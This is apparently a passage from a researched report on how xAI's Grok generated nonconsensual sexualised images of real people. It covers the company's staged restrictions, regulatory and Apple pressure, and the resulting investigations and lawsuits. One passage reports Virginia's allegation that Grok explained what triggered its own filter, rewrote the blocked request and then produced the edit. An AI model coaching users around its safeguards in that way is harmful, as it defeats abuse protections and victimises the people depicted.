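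Each access point has its own software, which runs whatever checks its operator has set on the user's photograph and request before passing them to the image model. A filter added to the software behind @Grok doesn't run when the same request arrives through the website. The Commissioner describes the three access points as distinct offerings that differ in technical integration and features, and xAI says it restricted them on different days.

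Grok Imagine ran behind all three, so a change to the model itself would have affected them all. xAI doesn't seem to have retrained the model in January, and might not have been able to in 11 days. But it could have put a single check in front of the model for every request.

The "Edit Image" button on X pictures opened the Grok website, where the rules for @Grok didn't apply. This probably explains how The Verge could use the button for free the day after a paywall went up on "Grok". Users would reasonably assume that X's new rules covered the button, because it appeared on X.

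xAI itself told the Commissioner that @Grok had needed no separate privacy assessment because the account was only "an alternative means of access" to existing services. If so, a request that xAI considered too dangerous for @Grok was too dangerous for the website as well. In fairness, public posting does make @Grok the most urgent one to fix, and starting there was sensible. The mistake was to announce the first fix in terms that sounded as if the job was finished.

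### xAI's replies

xAI mostly replied to journalists with an automated message reading "Legacy Media Lies". Nolan received it when asking about the paywall, and Reuters received it repeatedly when asking about its tests. xAI didn't dispute any particular result in these replies.

In March 2026, X Corp. told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half. The Commissioner objected that X Corp. hadn't given the original total. The remaining number could be about 136,000 sexualised images a day if the baseline was the rate estimated for early January, or a few hundred if the baseline was much smaller.

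The figure X Corp. claimed is also surprisingly low. If the share of people in minimal attire fell as far as AI Forensics found while a paywall reduced the total number of pictures, the number of such pictures on @Grok should have dropped by more than 80%. The two figures aren't necessarily inconsistent, because X Corp. may have counted only posts that broke its rules, or found more of them because its staff were looking harder. Outsiders can't check the claim because X Corp. gave neither a definition nor a starting number.

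xAI had no such figure for standalone Grok. It told the Commissioner that it had no reliable method for estimating how many harmful deepfakes users had made there. That makes its confidence in the restrictions hard to justify, because a company that can't count the abuse before or after a change can't know whether the change worked.

In a privacy assessment updated in March 2026, X Corp. wrote that the December incident showed the "effectiveness" of its response protocol. The Commissioner disagreed. Millions of sexualised images are estimated to have been posted before the first restriction, which is hard to reconcile with X Corp.'s claim.

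### Restrictions after January

By June 2026 xAI had extended its paywall to the standalone service. Free users could no longer make pictures or videos in the Imagine tab and could make only a limited number in the Chat tab. xAI also said it had become better at recognising requests to remove or alter clothing and at detecting images of minors, and that it was testing a system that would consider the context of a request. Unlike the January paywall, these measures address what Grok can generate. xAI described the changes to the Commissioner after he had shared his preliminary findings, but he still concluded that the companies hadn't shown that their safeguards worked.

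He had asked them to suspend Grok Imagine until they could show it. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that they refused but agreed to quarterly progress reports and independent audits. The audits are to cover all three access points and include statistics on effectiveness. They could provide the best evidence anyone can get, since the auditors should be able to see refused requests and private images that reporters can't.

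The companies also told the Commissioner that they were proactively searching for abusive images, xAI across social media sites and X Corp. on X. WIRED found dozens of sexual deepfakes on xAI's own website in the same week in June that the Commissioner published his findings. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), a French report on WIRED's investigation, says the deepfakes showed celebrities and an elected American politician. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a Ukrainian report, adds that some were photorealistic and others stylised, and that some became unavailable after WIRED asked about them.

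The finding suggests that xAI was not checking its own shared pages thoroughly. It is weaker evidence that the filters were failing, because a picture online in June could have been made months earlier. But both reports also describe users getting around the restrictions, and Clubic noted that guides to doing so were circulating openly, so the filters were probably failing too.

Ofcom's statement in October offers some support for xAI. Ofcom said that the company, after discussions with the regulator in January, blocked people from using standalone Grok to generate or view pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Ofcom did not give the exact date of the block or any test results. At least one of the Reuters reporters who got such pictures that month was in London, so the block either came after those requests or let many of them through.

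The later British restrictions stop people with UK internet addresses from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic pictures made with standalone Grok's image tools, whether or not the pictures show a real person. xAI also barred its companion chatbots, animated characters such as "Ani", from sexually explicit conversations with British users. Ofcom presents these changes as a way to keep children in Britain from seeing pornography. They should also reduce explicit NCII made by British users, but bikini edits aren't pornography, so preventing those still depends on the January block.

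### Had the restrictions become effective by December 2026?

The most recent outside test on record comes from Virginia's lawsuit, filed on 23 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued as Grok AI Allegedly Generated Over 20,000 Sexualised*, state investigators found that Grok sometimes blocked an edit, then carried out a very similar one after they reworded the request. When they asked why it had refused, Grok identified what had triggered the filter, rewrote the request and carried out the new version when asked. According to the complaint, Grok never prompted the user to state whether the photograph showed a real person or whether that person had agreed.

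These allegations come from a party trying to win a case, and the report doesn't give the number or dates of the attempts. If they're accurate, the design has a basic flaw, because users can learn how to get past the image model's checks from the same chatbot that passes their requests to it. A filter on the finished picture would be harder to evade by rewording a request, since it checks the picture itself. In a statement reported in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued by Two US States*, X's safety team said that automated classifiers screen requests to Grok and review its outputs, and that the team tests these protections continually.

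For @Grok alone, the restrictions arguably worked within about three weeks of the "Edit Image" button's launch. AI Forensics measured a drop in sexual images in mid-January, and Reuters confirmed in February that @Grok was no longer publicly posting them in large numbers. But the Commissioner found that people could still make sexual deepfakes and share them on X after the companies' initial measures.

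For Grok as a whole, only a minimum is known for the delay before an effective restriction. Reuters was still getting sexualised images on 28 January, 35 days after the button launched on 24 December and 230 days after the Glamour article. The Commissioner published his findings on 11 June, 169 days after the button launched, but he reported a lack of proof that the safeguards worked, not a new failed test. If Virginia's investigators ran their tests shortly before the state sued, the minimum is close to 11 months.

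## What forced the changes in January 2026?

Government demands probably did the most to force xAI and X to restrict Grok, and a private threat from Apple probably helped. The evidence is circumstantial, because neither xAI nor X is known to have said that any of this pressure made it act.

Four tests help to separate causes from coincidences: whether the pressure came before the change, whether it could have hurt the companies, whether the companies changed what someone had asked them to change, and whether anyone involved has said that the pressure was the reason. Because so many people were complaining in early January, almost every complaint passes the first test, so the other three are more useful.

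| Date in January 2026 | What happened | What the companies stood to lose |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | India told X to stop Grok's obscene images and report back within 72 hours | Legal protection for what users post in India |
| 3 | Malaysia's regulator sent X a notice | Access to Malaysian users |
| 5 | Ofcom gave X until 9 January to explain how it was protecting people in Britain | Up to 10% of worldwide revenue |
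| 8 | Malaysia's regulator sent xAI a notice | Access to Malaysian users |
| 8 | The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok | Nothing immediate |
| 8, at night | xAI limited @Grok's image tools to subscribers | |
| 9 | Three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores | New downloads |
| 10–11 | Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok | Users in both countries |
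| 12 | Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X | Up to 10% of worldwide revenue |
| 14 | California announced an investigation | Penalties for each violation |
| 14 | X announced the wider block on revealing edits | |
| 16 | The Philippines blocked Grok | Users in the Philippines |
| Day unknown | Apple threatened to remove the Grok app | New downloads and updates on iPhones |

### Demands before the paywall

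Pressure from Ofcom is the most plausible explanation for the paywall. Ofcom (2026) says that it contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave the company until Friday 9 January to explain what it had done to protect British users. X replied in time. xAI introduced the paywall on the night of Thursday 8 January, when it was probably already Friday in London. The deadline gave X an obvious reason to have a measure in place before it replied, and charging for the feature was probably quick to arrange because X already had a subscription system.

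Ofcom could also fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the worst cases, it could ask a court to order advertisers and payment providers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it in Britain. But it had used these powers sparingly. By January it had investigated more than 90 platforms under the Online Safety Act and issued six fines, and it was still announcing its first £1 million fine as a milestone.

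Outsiders can't check whether the paywall matched Ofcom's demand. In *Freedom of Information request* (2026), its published reply to a request for its messages to X, Ofcom confirmed that it held them but said the law barred it from releasing them. Ofcom may have asked X for specific changes, or only for an explanation.

India's demand came earlier and was more specific. Kerala Kaumudi's *'Remove AI-generated explicit content within 72 hours'; Central govt's ultimatum to X* (2026) reports that opposition MP Priyanka Chaturvedi had complained to the government before it acted. On 2 January the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology wrote to X's chief compliance officer in India, according to News On AIR's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issues notice to X* (2026). The Wire's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology orders X to remove obscene content*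 (2026) notes that X had to respond by 5 January.

The ministry threatened to take away X's safe harbour, the rule that protects a platform from liability for what its users post, according to New Kerala's *India Cracks Down on X Over AI-Generated Obscene Content*. It also threatened X's "responsible officers", as quoted in IANS's *Centre cracks down on X over AI-driven obscene, nude & indecent content*. X's employees in Delhi may worry more about being prosecuted themselves than about a fine the company can pay out of revenue.

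The Indian ministry wanted X to prevent Grok from generating obscene pictures at all, which a paywall doesn't do. The filter that xAI says it put on @Grok the same day as the paywall is much closer to what India had asked for.

Malaysia's communications regulator wrote to X on 3 January and to xAI on 8 January, and judged the replies "insufficient to prevent harm or ensure legal compliance" (Fortune, 2026). One reason, according to a commentary by RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, is that the safeguards mostly relied on users reporting pictures after Grok had made them.

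The European Commission's order looks more like a coincidence than a cause. On Thursday 8 January, hours before the paywall, a spokesperson announced that X must keep all its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026. The order extended one from the previous year about X's algorithms and illegal content, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. It didn't require X to change Grok, and The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* reports that the Commission had not opened an investigation into the chatbot. X's lawyers would still have understood that a regulator wants documents kept in case it investigates. The Commission had called the images unlawful that Monday, and Ireland's online safety regulator was in contact with the Commission that week, according to Law Society Gazette's *British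 watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026). But the formal EU investigation did not open until 26 January, after both restrictions, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Probed by EU Over Grok’s Spread of Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports.

### Blocks and investigations before the second restriction

Indonesia and Malaysia went from threatening action to blocking Grok that weekend. Indonesia was the first country to block it, on Saturday 10 January, according to Nangoy (2026), in *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*. Malaysia followed on Sunday. Ng and Tarigan (2026), in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*, quote an Indonesian official's finding that Grok lacked effective safeguards against pornographic pictures made from photographs of Indonesian residents. Malaysia's regulator said access would stay blocked until the companies put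 effective safeguards in place.

These blocks easily pass the first two tests. They came before 14 January, and xAI had already lost users because of them, though it isn't clear how many. Both governments blocked Grok but not X, so the larger business was safe for the moment.

Britain increased the pressure on X on Monday 12 January, when Ofcom opened its investigation. Ng and Tarigan report that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told Parliament that X could face a fine and a court order blocking the site. She also announced plans to make it a crime for companies to supply nudification tools, and said of X, "They can choose to act sooner".

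X announced the second restriction two days later, and its two rules suggest different causes. The location block, which applied only where revealing pictures of real people are illegal, is the kind of change a national regulator can demand. Ofcom had pointed out on 12 January that British law doesn't require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see, and that platforms have ways to protect people in Britain without affecting users elsewhere. The block also follows Musk's principle that Grok should obey each country's laws, so it doesn't show which government he had in mind, if any.

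The other rule, on edits by @Grok, applied everywhere, including places where such pictures are legal. No single regulator could have required this. Companies sometimes apply one rule everywhere because it is simpler, but the worldwide scope is also consistent with pressure that didn't depend on national law, such as bad publicity or a threat from Apple.

This rule may also be older than the announcement. If xAI is right that its filter on @Grok was running from 8 January, the blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia came too late to cause it. They could still have led xAI to extend the filter to Grok on X and the standalone app.

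California's investigation probably came too late to cause either restriction. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, announced it on 14 January. KPBS's *California investigates Elon Musk’s AI company after ‘avalanche’ of complaints* describes the paywall but not the wider block, which suggests that he announced it before the block. But a few hours is very little time to design a location block covering several countries.

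However, X already faced the threat of legal action in California before the investigation began. AB 621, a state law that had been in force for only two weeks, lets public prosecutors sue companies that "recklessly aid and abet" the distribution of sexual deepfakes. A website that doesn't comply within 30 days can face penalties of $25,000 per violation. KPBS reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the law, had contacted prosecutors the week before to remind them they could use it. Governor Gavin Newsom had also called for an investigation. X's lawyers could therefore have expected a case, but nobody involved has said that this influenced the restrictions.

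The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada had been investigating X since February 2025 over its use of personal information to train AI. On 14 January 2026 it decided to expand the investigation to cover the explicit images. It opened the new complaints on 15 January, too late to have forced the changes.

### What the governments got in return

The clearest case of xAI accepting a restriction in exchange for access was in the Philippines, after the main changes. The government blocked Grok on 16 January. Interaksyon's *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026) reports that five days later, the country's cybercrime agency announced it would restore access because xAI had promised to stop using "any content manipulation". DZRH's *CICC lifts ban on Grok AI after xAI commits to safety reforms* adds that the promise covered the local version of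 Grok. xAI had lost users because of the block, and the change it promised matched the complaint.

Malaysia ended its block on 23 January, two days after officials met representatives of X. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) quotes the regulator as saying that X had "confirmed that the required security measures have been implemented". The word "required" suggests that Malaysia had given X a list of demands, in which case the measures would match it fairly closely.

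Malaysia and the Philippines both restored access on the basis of the company's assurances. A few days later, Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain were still getting sexualised pictures from Grok. The two cases are therefore better evidence that blocks can extract promises than that they can make Grok safe. Grok may have been stricter in Malaysia and the Philippines, but the results elsewhere are a good reason to test a safeguard before lifting a block.

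### How press reports and testimony reached officials

Journalists, researchers and victims supplied much of the information officials acted on. India's ministry cited reports that people were targeting women with manipulated prompts and fake accounts, according to Storyboard18's *MeitY issues notice to X over misuse of Grok AI* (2026). The ministry also objected that users were altering pictures women had posted of themselves, New Kerala reports. Ofcom referred to "deeply concerning reports", and Canada's commissioner mentioned several media reports. Bonta pointed to a Reuters investigation and asked Californians to report images of themselves or their children.

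Early articles mattered more than the widely cited totals. Bloomberg Law reported on sexualised images of minors on 2 January, the day of India's notice. Bouchaud's analysis for AI Forensics appeared early in the month. *EU Orders X to Preserve Data Amid Sexualised Deepfakes Furore* (Tsimitakis, 2026) links the European Commission's order to a report on manipulated pictures, many of them of women under 30. That report appears to be Bouchaud's. Genevieve Oh's hourly figure covered 5 and 6 January, so it could have added to the pressure before the paywall but came too late to influence the demands from India or Ofcom.

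The Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate of 3 million images played no part in the changes. The Center was still checking on 15 January which of the pictures of children remained online, so it published the estimate after both restrictions. The count of 1.8 million by Conger and colleagues covers the period up to 8 January, so it could not have caused the paywall.

Publicity alone had not been enough in 2025, when no known restriction on undressing edits followed the articles about them. In January 2026 there were far more images, and officials who could fine or block the companies were also objecting. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) says that the second restriction followed "widespread criticism", much of which came from officials with such powers.

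### Apple's private threat

Apple and Google can remove apps from their stores, and Grok appeared to break both companies' rules. iDrop News' *Is Apple’s ‘Safe’ App Store a Myth?* quotes the Apple rules that senators cited, which bar "offensive" or "just plain creepy" content and overtly sexual material. The senators argued that Google's policies also prohibited nonconsensual sexual images.

Senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján wrote to Apple and Google on Friday 9 January, asking them to remove X and Grok from their app stores until X had dealt with the violations. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters (*Democratic senators demand Apple, Google take X and Grok off app stores*, 2026). The letter came after the paywall, so it can only have influenced what followed. *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Wyden's office, cites researchers' findings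 that the Grok app had made more than 70 sexualised images of children since August, so the senators also knew of the research.

The app stores took no public action and kept both apps available, and KPBS reported that downloads of Grok were rising. Apple was already pressing both companies privately, or soon would be. It described its actions in a letter to the senators dated 30 January, which NBC News obtained and published in April.

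According to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*, Apple contacted the teams behind X and Grok after receiving complaints and seeing news coverage, found that both apps broke its guidelines, and demanded a plan to improve moderation. It rejected the first update to Grok because the changes "didn't go far enough". When the companies submitted new versions of both apps, Apple decided that X had largely fixed its violations but rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app. It approved Grok after further changes.

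Grok therefore needed at least three attempts, although the summary of The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* says the second one passed.

MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) calls Apple "the instigator of the changes", but the evidence doesn't establish this. None of the accounts gives dates for Apple's first contact or its rejections, so Apple may have acted before the paywall, between the two restrictions, or after both. Apple also had a reason to stress its role, because it was answering senators who had accused it of ignoring the problem. X responded to NBC's story with a statement about its safeguards, and the part MacRumors quotes neither confirms nor disputes Apple's account.

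xAI's changes partly match what Apple wanted. Apple was satisfied with X before it was satisfied with Grok, and xAI's restrictions worked on public X posts well before they worked in the standalone app. But two of the January changes don't look like responses to Apple. A paywall doesn't make a picture less offensive, and blocking pictures only where they are illegal would still leave iPhone users elsewhere with an app that breaks Apple's rules.

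Apple also required less than an effective restriction. It approved Grok because the app had "substantially improved", at most three days after Reuters' last successful tests. In April, NBC News found dozens of nonconsensual sexualised images that Grok had made over the previous month, though far fewer than in January.

#### Why the stores seldom remove large apps

Removal is a strong threat because most people get their phone apps from Apple's or Google's store. New users can't download a removed app from the store, and existing users stop getting updates, including security fixes. Grok was competing with ChatGPT and Gemini for customers, so even a few weeks outside the stores could have done lasting damage. A store can also act faster than a regulator can impose a fine, because it doesn't need to go to court or issue a provisional decision first.

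Removing the X app would have had limited effect, since people could still have used Grok through the website, where most of the same tools were available. It would also have cut new users off from a social network that people mostly use for lawful purposes. These are decent reasons to warn a company before removing its app, especially if the warning gets results.

A less flattering explanation is that the stores go easy on rich developers. heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* notes that critics have had the same suspicion about Meta's apps. The senators contrasted the stores' handling of Grok with that of apps for reporting immigration officers' activities, which Apple and Google quickly removed under pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. So the stores can move fast when a powerful government asks, but in January the request came from three opposition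 senators and concerned an app owned by the world's richest man. iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* nevertheless concludes that Apple hadn't entirely ignored the problem, though it should have done more.

Both stores had also let smaller nudification apps through. The Tech Transparency Project's 2026 download count covered apps it had found in the stores, so size can't be the only reason for weak enforcement. *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026), from Senator Ossoff's office, raised the wider problem and quoted a middle-school pupil who said that people "can’t feel safe" coming to school after fake nudes of students had spread there. An app reviewer can easily miss an undressing tool whose developer calls it a photo editor, but Grok was harder to miss in January because it was in the news every day.

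No similar private warning from Google seems to have become public. Google may have sent one, or it may have left the warning to Apple.

### Did the companies act on their own?

xAI and X Corp. told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that they were taking "immediate action" whenever they learned of such content. Timing gives them some support. By their account they started investigating on 28 December, five days before India's notice, which is the earliest official demand in this record. Government pressure therefore can't explain why they began looking, although it may explain what they did next.

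Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, defended X along the same lines on 9 January. She wrote that new technology always has technical bugs and that X "acts promptly", according to The London Economic.

The restrictions look more like an attempt to keep as much of the feature as possible than like bug fixes. A company that considered undressing strangers a fault would have no reason to keep the feature for paying users or in countries where it is legal, and it would also want the fix in the standalone app.

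The paywall fits the companies' view that users are responsible for what they make. The Independent quotes a statement from X saying that charging would help to hold people who abused @Grok accountable, and Musk had already promised "consequences" for people who made illegal content. So the companies may have chosen the form of the first restriction themselves, even if Ofcom's deadline influenced when they introduced it. Charging also brought in money, or at least saved the cost of making thousands of free pictures an hour, and the public record doesn't show how much this motive mattered compared with the official one.

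### The US government pushed the other way

The Trump administration opposed foreign action against X, which should have made British and EU threats less worrying to the company. Fortune (2026) reports that the administration had barred five Europeans from entering the United States in December for allegedly pressing technology firms to censor American views. The State Department had also told some embassies in Europe to lobby against parts of the EU's Digital Services Act.

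On Tuesday 13 January, Sarah Rogers, a US under secretary of state, said that "nothing is off the table" if Britain banned X. The Washington Examiner's *US issues stark warning to UK over potential ban of Musk’s X* adds that the options reportedly included banning British officials from travelling to the United States. Rogers also claimed that Britain wanted to suppress political views it disliked. Techdirt's *State Department Threatens UK Over Grok Investigation* (2026) called that claim nonsense, because Britain was investigating sexual pictures of real people, including minors. Musk had called the British government "fascist" the previous weekend.

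Rogers's claim about Britain's motive is weak, since Indonesia, Malaysia and India had acted against the same pictures and are unlikely to share a British grudge against Musk. Her concern about a ban is more reasonable, because blocking all of X would also take the platform away from millions of people who had never asked Grok for such pictures. Ofcom describes such a block as a significant step.

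X announced the wider restriction the day after Rogers spoke, so American support evidently didn't persuade the companies to leave Grok unchanged. It may have encouraged them to do less, but it couldn't protect them from Apple, California or the governments in Asia that had already blocked Grok.

### Which pressures probably mattered?

Ofcom's deadline is the most likely trigger for the paywall, because of its timing and the size of the possible fine. India's demand more closely matches the filter that xAI says it introduced the same day. The timing of the Commission's order to keep documents was probably a coincidence.

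The country blocks and Ofcom's investigation are the best-supported explanations for the changes announced on 14 January. Both came shortly before the announcement and carried real costs for the company, and one of the changes, the location block, is what a company would offer to governments that enforce national laws. California's investigation added pressure from inside the United States but probably came too late to shape the announcement.

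Apple is the only party known to have told the companies privately that a particular fix wasn't good enough. Its threat probably explains some of the later changes to the standalone app. The threat may also explain the announcements of 8 and 14 January, but Apple hasn't published the dates needed to tell. If its first rejection came before 8 January, the case that Apple started the process would be as strong as the case for Ofcom.

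## What have investigations and lawsuits established since January 2026?

Of the main official investigations into Grok's sexual images, only Canada's had published its findings by early December 2026. It found that X Corp. and xAI had broken federal privacy law. European regulators and prosecutors had not finished their investigations, and the two American states that sued in November had only made allegations.

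| Case | Began | Latest known position | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, privacy law | 15 January | The Privacy Commissioner found against both companies on 11 June and is monitoring what they promised | Yes, but not a binding order |
| Britain, online safety law | 12 January | In October, Ofcom turned from collecting evidence to deciding whether X complied | None |
| European Union, Digital Services Act | 26 January | Undecided on 3 December | None |
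| Ireland and Britain, data protection law | 2026 | No published decision known | None known |
| France, criminal law | Before 3 February | Investigating judges have had the case since 7 May | None known |
| California, state law | 14 January | Still open in late April | None known |
| Ashley St. Clair's suit against xAI | January | No later step known | None known |
| Virginia's and Oregon's consumer protection suits | 23 November | Both states have filed complaints | None |

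### Canada: did the companies have consent?

Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, first had to show that Canadian law applied to X Corp. and xAI, both American companies. The law applies to a business with a "real and substantial connection" to Canada, even if it has no office there. X Corp. reported about 8.8 million daily users in Canada and xAI about 1.3 million, and both have paying subscribers there.

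He then asked whether the companies had valid consent to use people's photographs in this way. Canada's private-sector privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), generally requires a business to get people's consent before collecting, using or disclosing information about them. The Commissioner's guidelines call for express (explicit) consent when the information is sensitive, when people wouldn't reasonably expect the use, or when the use leaves a meaningful risk of significant harm.

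Sexual deepfakes met all three conditions. The Commissioner considered them deeply invasive. He found that people who post a holiday photograph for friends don't expect a stranger to turn it into a sexual picture, and that the person shown may face blackmail or lose a job because of it.

The companies used their argument that users are responsible as a legal defence. They argued that PIPEDA doesn't require them to get anyone's consent if the user, rather than the company, collects the photograph and does so for personal purposes.

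The Commissioner replied partly by citing the companies' own privacy policies. Under xAI's policy, the company may collect the pictures and requests users enter, along with Grok's outputs, to provide its service, and this includes information about other people. X's policy covers posts and users' interactions with them. This is a strong reply because it's hard for a company to claim a photograph as business data and then disown it when the result causes trouble. The company's part in the transaction also remains just as commercial when the user's purpose is personal.

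The Commissioner examined only sexualised deepfakes, and he required express consent because of how sensitive and harmful they are. He didn't decide what consent a tool needs for ordinary edits, such as changing a person's hairstyle. Extending the requirement to those edits could make ordinary photo editing illegal, since hardly anybody gets express consent from everyone in a group picture before brightening it.

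### Canada: was the purpose appropriate?

PIPEDA also limits businesses to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The Commissioner applied factors from an earlier court case: how sensitive the information is, whether the business has a genuine need, whether a less intrusive method could achieve the same result at a similar cost, and whether the benefit justifies the loss of privacy.

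Genuine need was the only factor that favored the companies, and only in part, because their legitimate interest in an image editor didn't extend to sexual deepfakes. The other factors counted against them. The Commissioner also faulted them for releasing the editor without properly assessing the risks.

xAI and X Corp. said that making sexual deepfakes had never been their purpose. The most contestable step in the findings is the Commissioner's answer to this. He defined the purpose as running an image service that is *capable* of making such pictures. A camera is capable of taking abusive pictures too, and few people would say that its manufacturer has an inappropriate purpose.

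The comparison with a camera is limited because a camera maker never receives the photograph, while xAI processes each image on its own systems and could refuse the request. The Commissioner also gave weight to the missing consent process and weak safeguards, not just the capability itself. Still, a court might instead find that the companies had a proper purpose but pursued it carelessly.

In the Commissioner's view, the difficulty of checking consent on a large social network didn't reduce the companies' obligations, because they had created that difficulty by choosing how to build and release the tool.

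His findings establish who was responsible under Canadian law, but he took no position on how many images Grok made. He relied on the companies' written submissions and on public sources. X Corp. told him that by 6 March 2026 it had removed 126 posts containing CSAM or NCII after reports from users in Canada. That count can't be compared with the worldwide estimate of 3 million sexualised images, because it leaves out posts that users in Canada didn't report and posts that X's staff judged acceptable.

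### What the companies refused and accepted in Canada

| Recommendation | Deadline | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend Grok Imagine on all products until the companies can show that their safeguards prevent sexualised deepfakes | Immediately | Refused |
| Set up a formal process to anticipate other privacy problems in image tools and new products | Six months | Accepted, though the companies said they already had such processes |
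| Provide an independent audit of the safeguards on all three access points | Every year until the problem is fully resolved | Accepted |
| Document regular searches for sexualised deepfakes that got past the safeguards | Six months | Accepted |
| Report progress on warnings to users and on better reporting and risk assessment | Three months | Accepted |

The companies also promised quarterly reports with statistics on how well their safeguards and removal systems work. The six-month deadlines run from the day the companies received the report, so they fall around 11 December 2026 if the companies received it on the day it was published.

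xAI and X Corp. argued that new safeguards made a suspension unnecessary. The Commissioner noticed that they described these safeguards mostly in the future tense, as measures that "will improve" detection. Without proof that they worked, he classed the complaint as "well-founded" and left it unresolved.

The companies could refuse because the Commissioner can't order anyone to comply, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada explains in *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), the news release published with the findings. Commissioner Dufresne wants Parliament to give his office the power to make orders and to fine companies that break privacy law.

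The suspension was the only recommendation that would have stopped new images immediately. It would also have taken the editor away from lawful users, so the companies had a reasonable objection. But the measures they accepted mostly require them to send information to the Commissioner, not to the public.

### Britain: Ofcom is deciding whether X complied

Ofcom can fine companies, but its case is narrower. In its October update, Ofcom said it had been examining how X assessed the risk of illegal content, how easily users could report it, and how X made decisions about those reports. It had not yet announced whether X had broken the law in any of these areas.

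Ofcom can't use this investigation to rule on how people made illegal images in the standalone Grok service, because of gaps in how the Online Safety Act covers chatbots. Any fine against X would therefore be for failures on the social network and wouldn't cover images made in the standalone service. Ofcom instead used talks to get xAI to restrict that service.

In October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation to illegal content and complaints. While collecting evidence, it had found that accounts without a verified adult age could sometimes still see pornography on X, and X had then changed its service. The change helped children in Britain, but Ofcom probably won't now rule on whether the earlier age checks broke the law.

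X, Meta, WhatsApp and TikTok also asked the High Court in London to overturn Ofcom notices requiring them to hand over data. The court dismissed the challenges on 30 October 2026, according to Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026). The article doesn't link the notices to the Grok investigation, but the judgment affects any case in which Ofcom needs a company's internal records.

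The court held that Ofcom decides what information it needs, and that judges will ask only whether its decision was rational. Judges will decide for themselves whether a notice is proportionate, but a company must produce evidence of the extra burden the notice creates, rather than complain about the general cost of compliance. The ruling should make it harder for X to slow an investigation by disputing each request, though the court left open whether many notices together might become excessive.

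### The European Union: does X's duty to assess risk cover Grok?

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Libnanews' *Grok* (2026) describes the case as an inquiry into how X assessed and limited the risks of deploying Grok on its platform.

One legal question is whether X had to assess Grok. Vergnolle, who has studied the corporate and technical links between the two, argues that each version of Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it. On either reading, X should have included the chatbot in its annual risk reports, but it didn't. She wants the Commission to rule that platforms can't leave integrated services out of these reports at their own discretion.

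Her argument is strongest for the @Grok account, which posted the pictures on X, and for the chatbot inside X. It is harder to apply to the standalone website, which people can use without visiting X. But the "Edit Image" button took users from pictures on X straight to that website, so X would struggle to call the website unrelated.

Vergnolle also calls the case a test of the DSA as a whole. She asks how the Commission will deal with disinformation or addictive design if it can't enforce the law where CSAM is involved and the content is plainly illegal. The stakes may well be that high, especially with the US government pressing Europe to enforce the act less strictly. But the Commission has to show that X failed to assess and reduce a risk. That depends mostly on the company's preparations, so the illegality of some pictures doesn't decide the case.

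The Commission opened proceedings against Meta over scam advertisements in April 2024 and issued preliminary findings in December 2026, about 32 months later. At that pace, X would receive preliminary findings about Grok in September 2028. This is a weak forecast because it rests on one case about advertising, and the Commission may treat sexual pictures of children as more urgent.

Even preliminary findings don't end a case. According to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules*, the company can then inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. The Commission can issue a final decision only after these steps, and that decision can include a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

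### Data protection inquiries in Ireland and Britain

Ireland's Data Protection Commission and Britain's Information Commissioner's Office are also investigating the Grok images. Their inquiries, like the Canadian one, concern the use of people's personal information. Neither regulator seems to have published a decision.

Gerke's *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* reports that the Irish regulator also acted in November 2026 to stop X from using certain data to train Grok. That dispute is about training data, and a decision on it wouldn't settle whether X and xAI could lawfully process a stranger's photograph to make a sexual picture.

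In October, the ICO announced that ten large AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Stability AI, had made or promised changes to how they handle personal data. xAI wasn't among them. The ICO didn't give a reason, but it may have left xAI out because it was already investigating the company.

### France: investigating judges took over in May

The French case is the only one in this group that could lead to a criminal conviction, and it covers much more than Grok's images. On 3 February, French police and the EU police agency Europol searched X's Paris office. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026), which draws on Deutsche Welle, reports that X was suspected of promoting far-right extremist content and allowing Grok to make sexual deepfakes of women and children. Investigators were also looking at Holocaust denial by Grok.

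Prosecutors summoned Elon Musk for questioning on 20 April, but he didn't appear. The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that they wanted to ask about manipulated algorithms, fraudulent data extraction and complicity in distributing CSAM.

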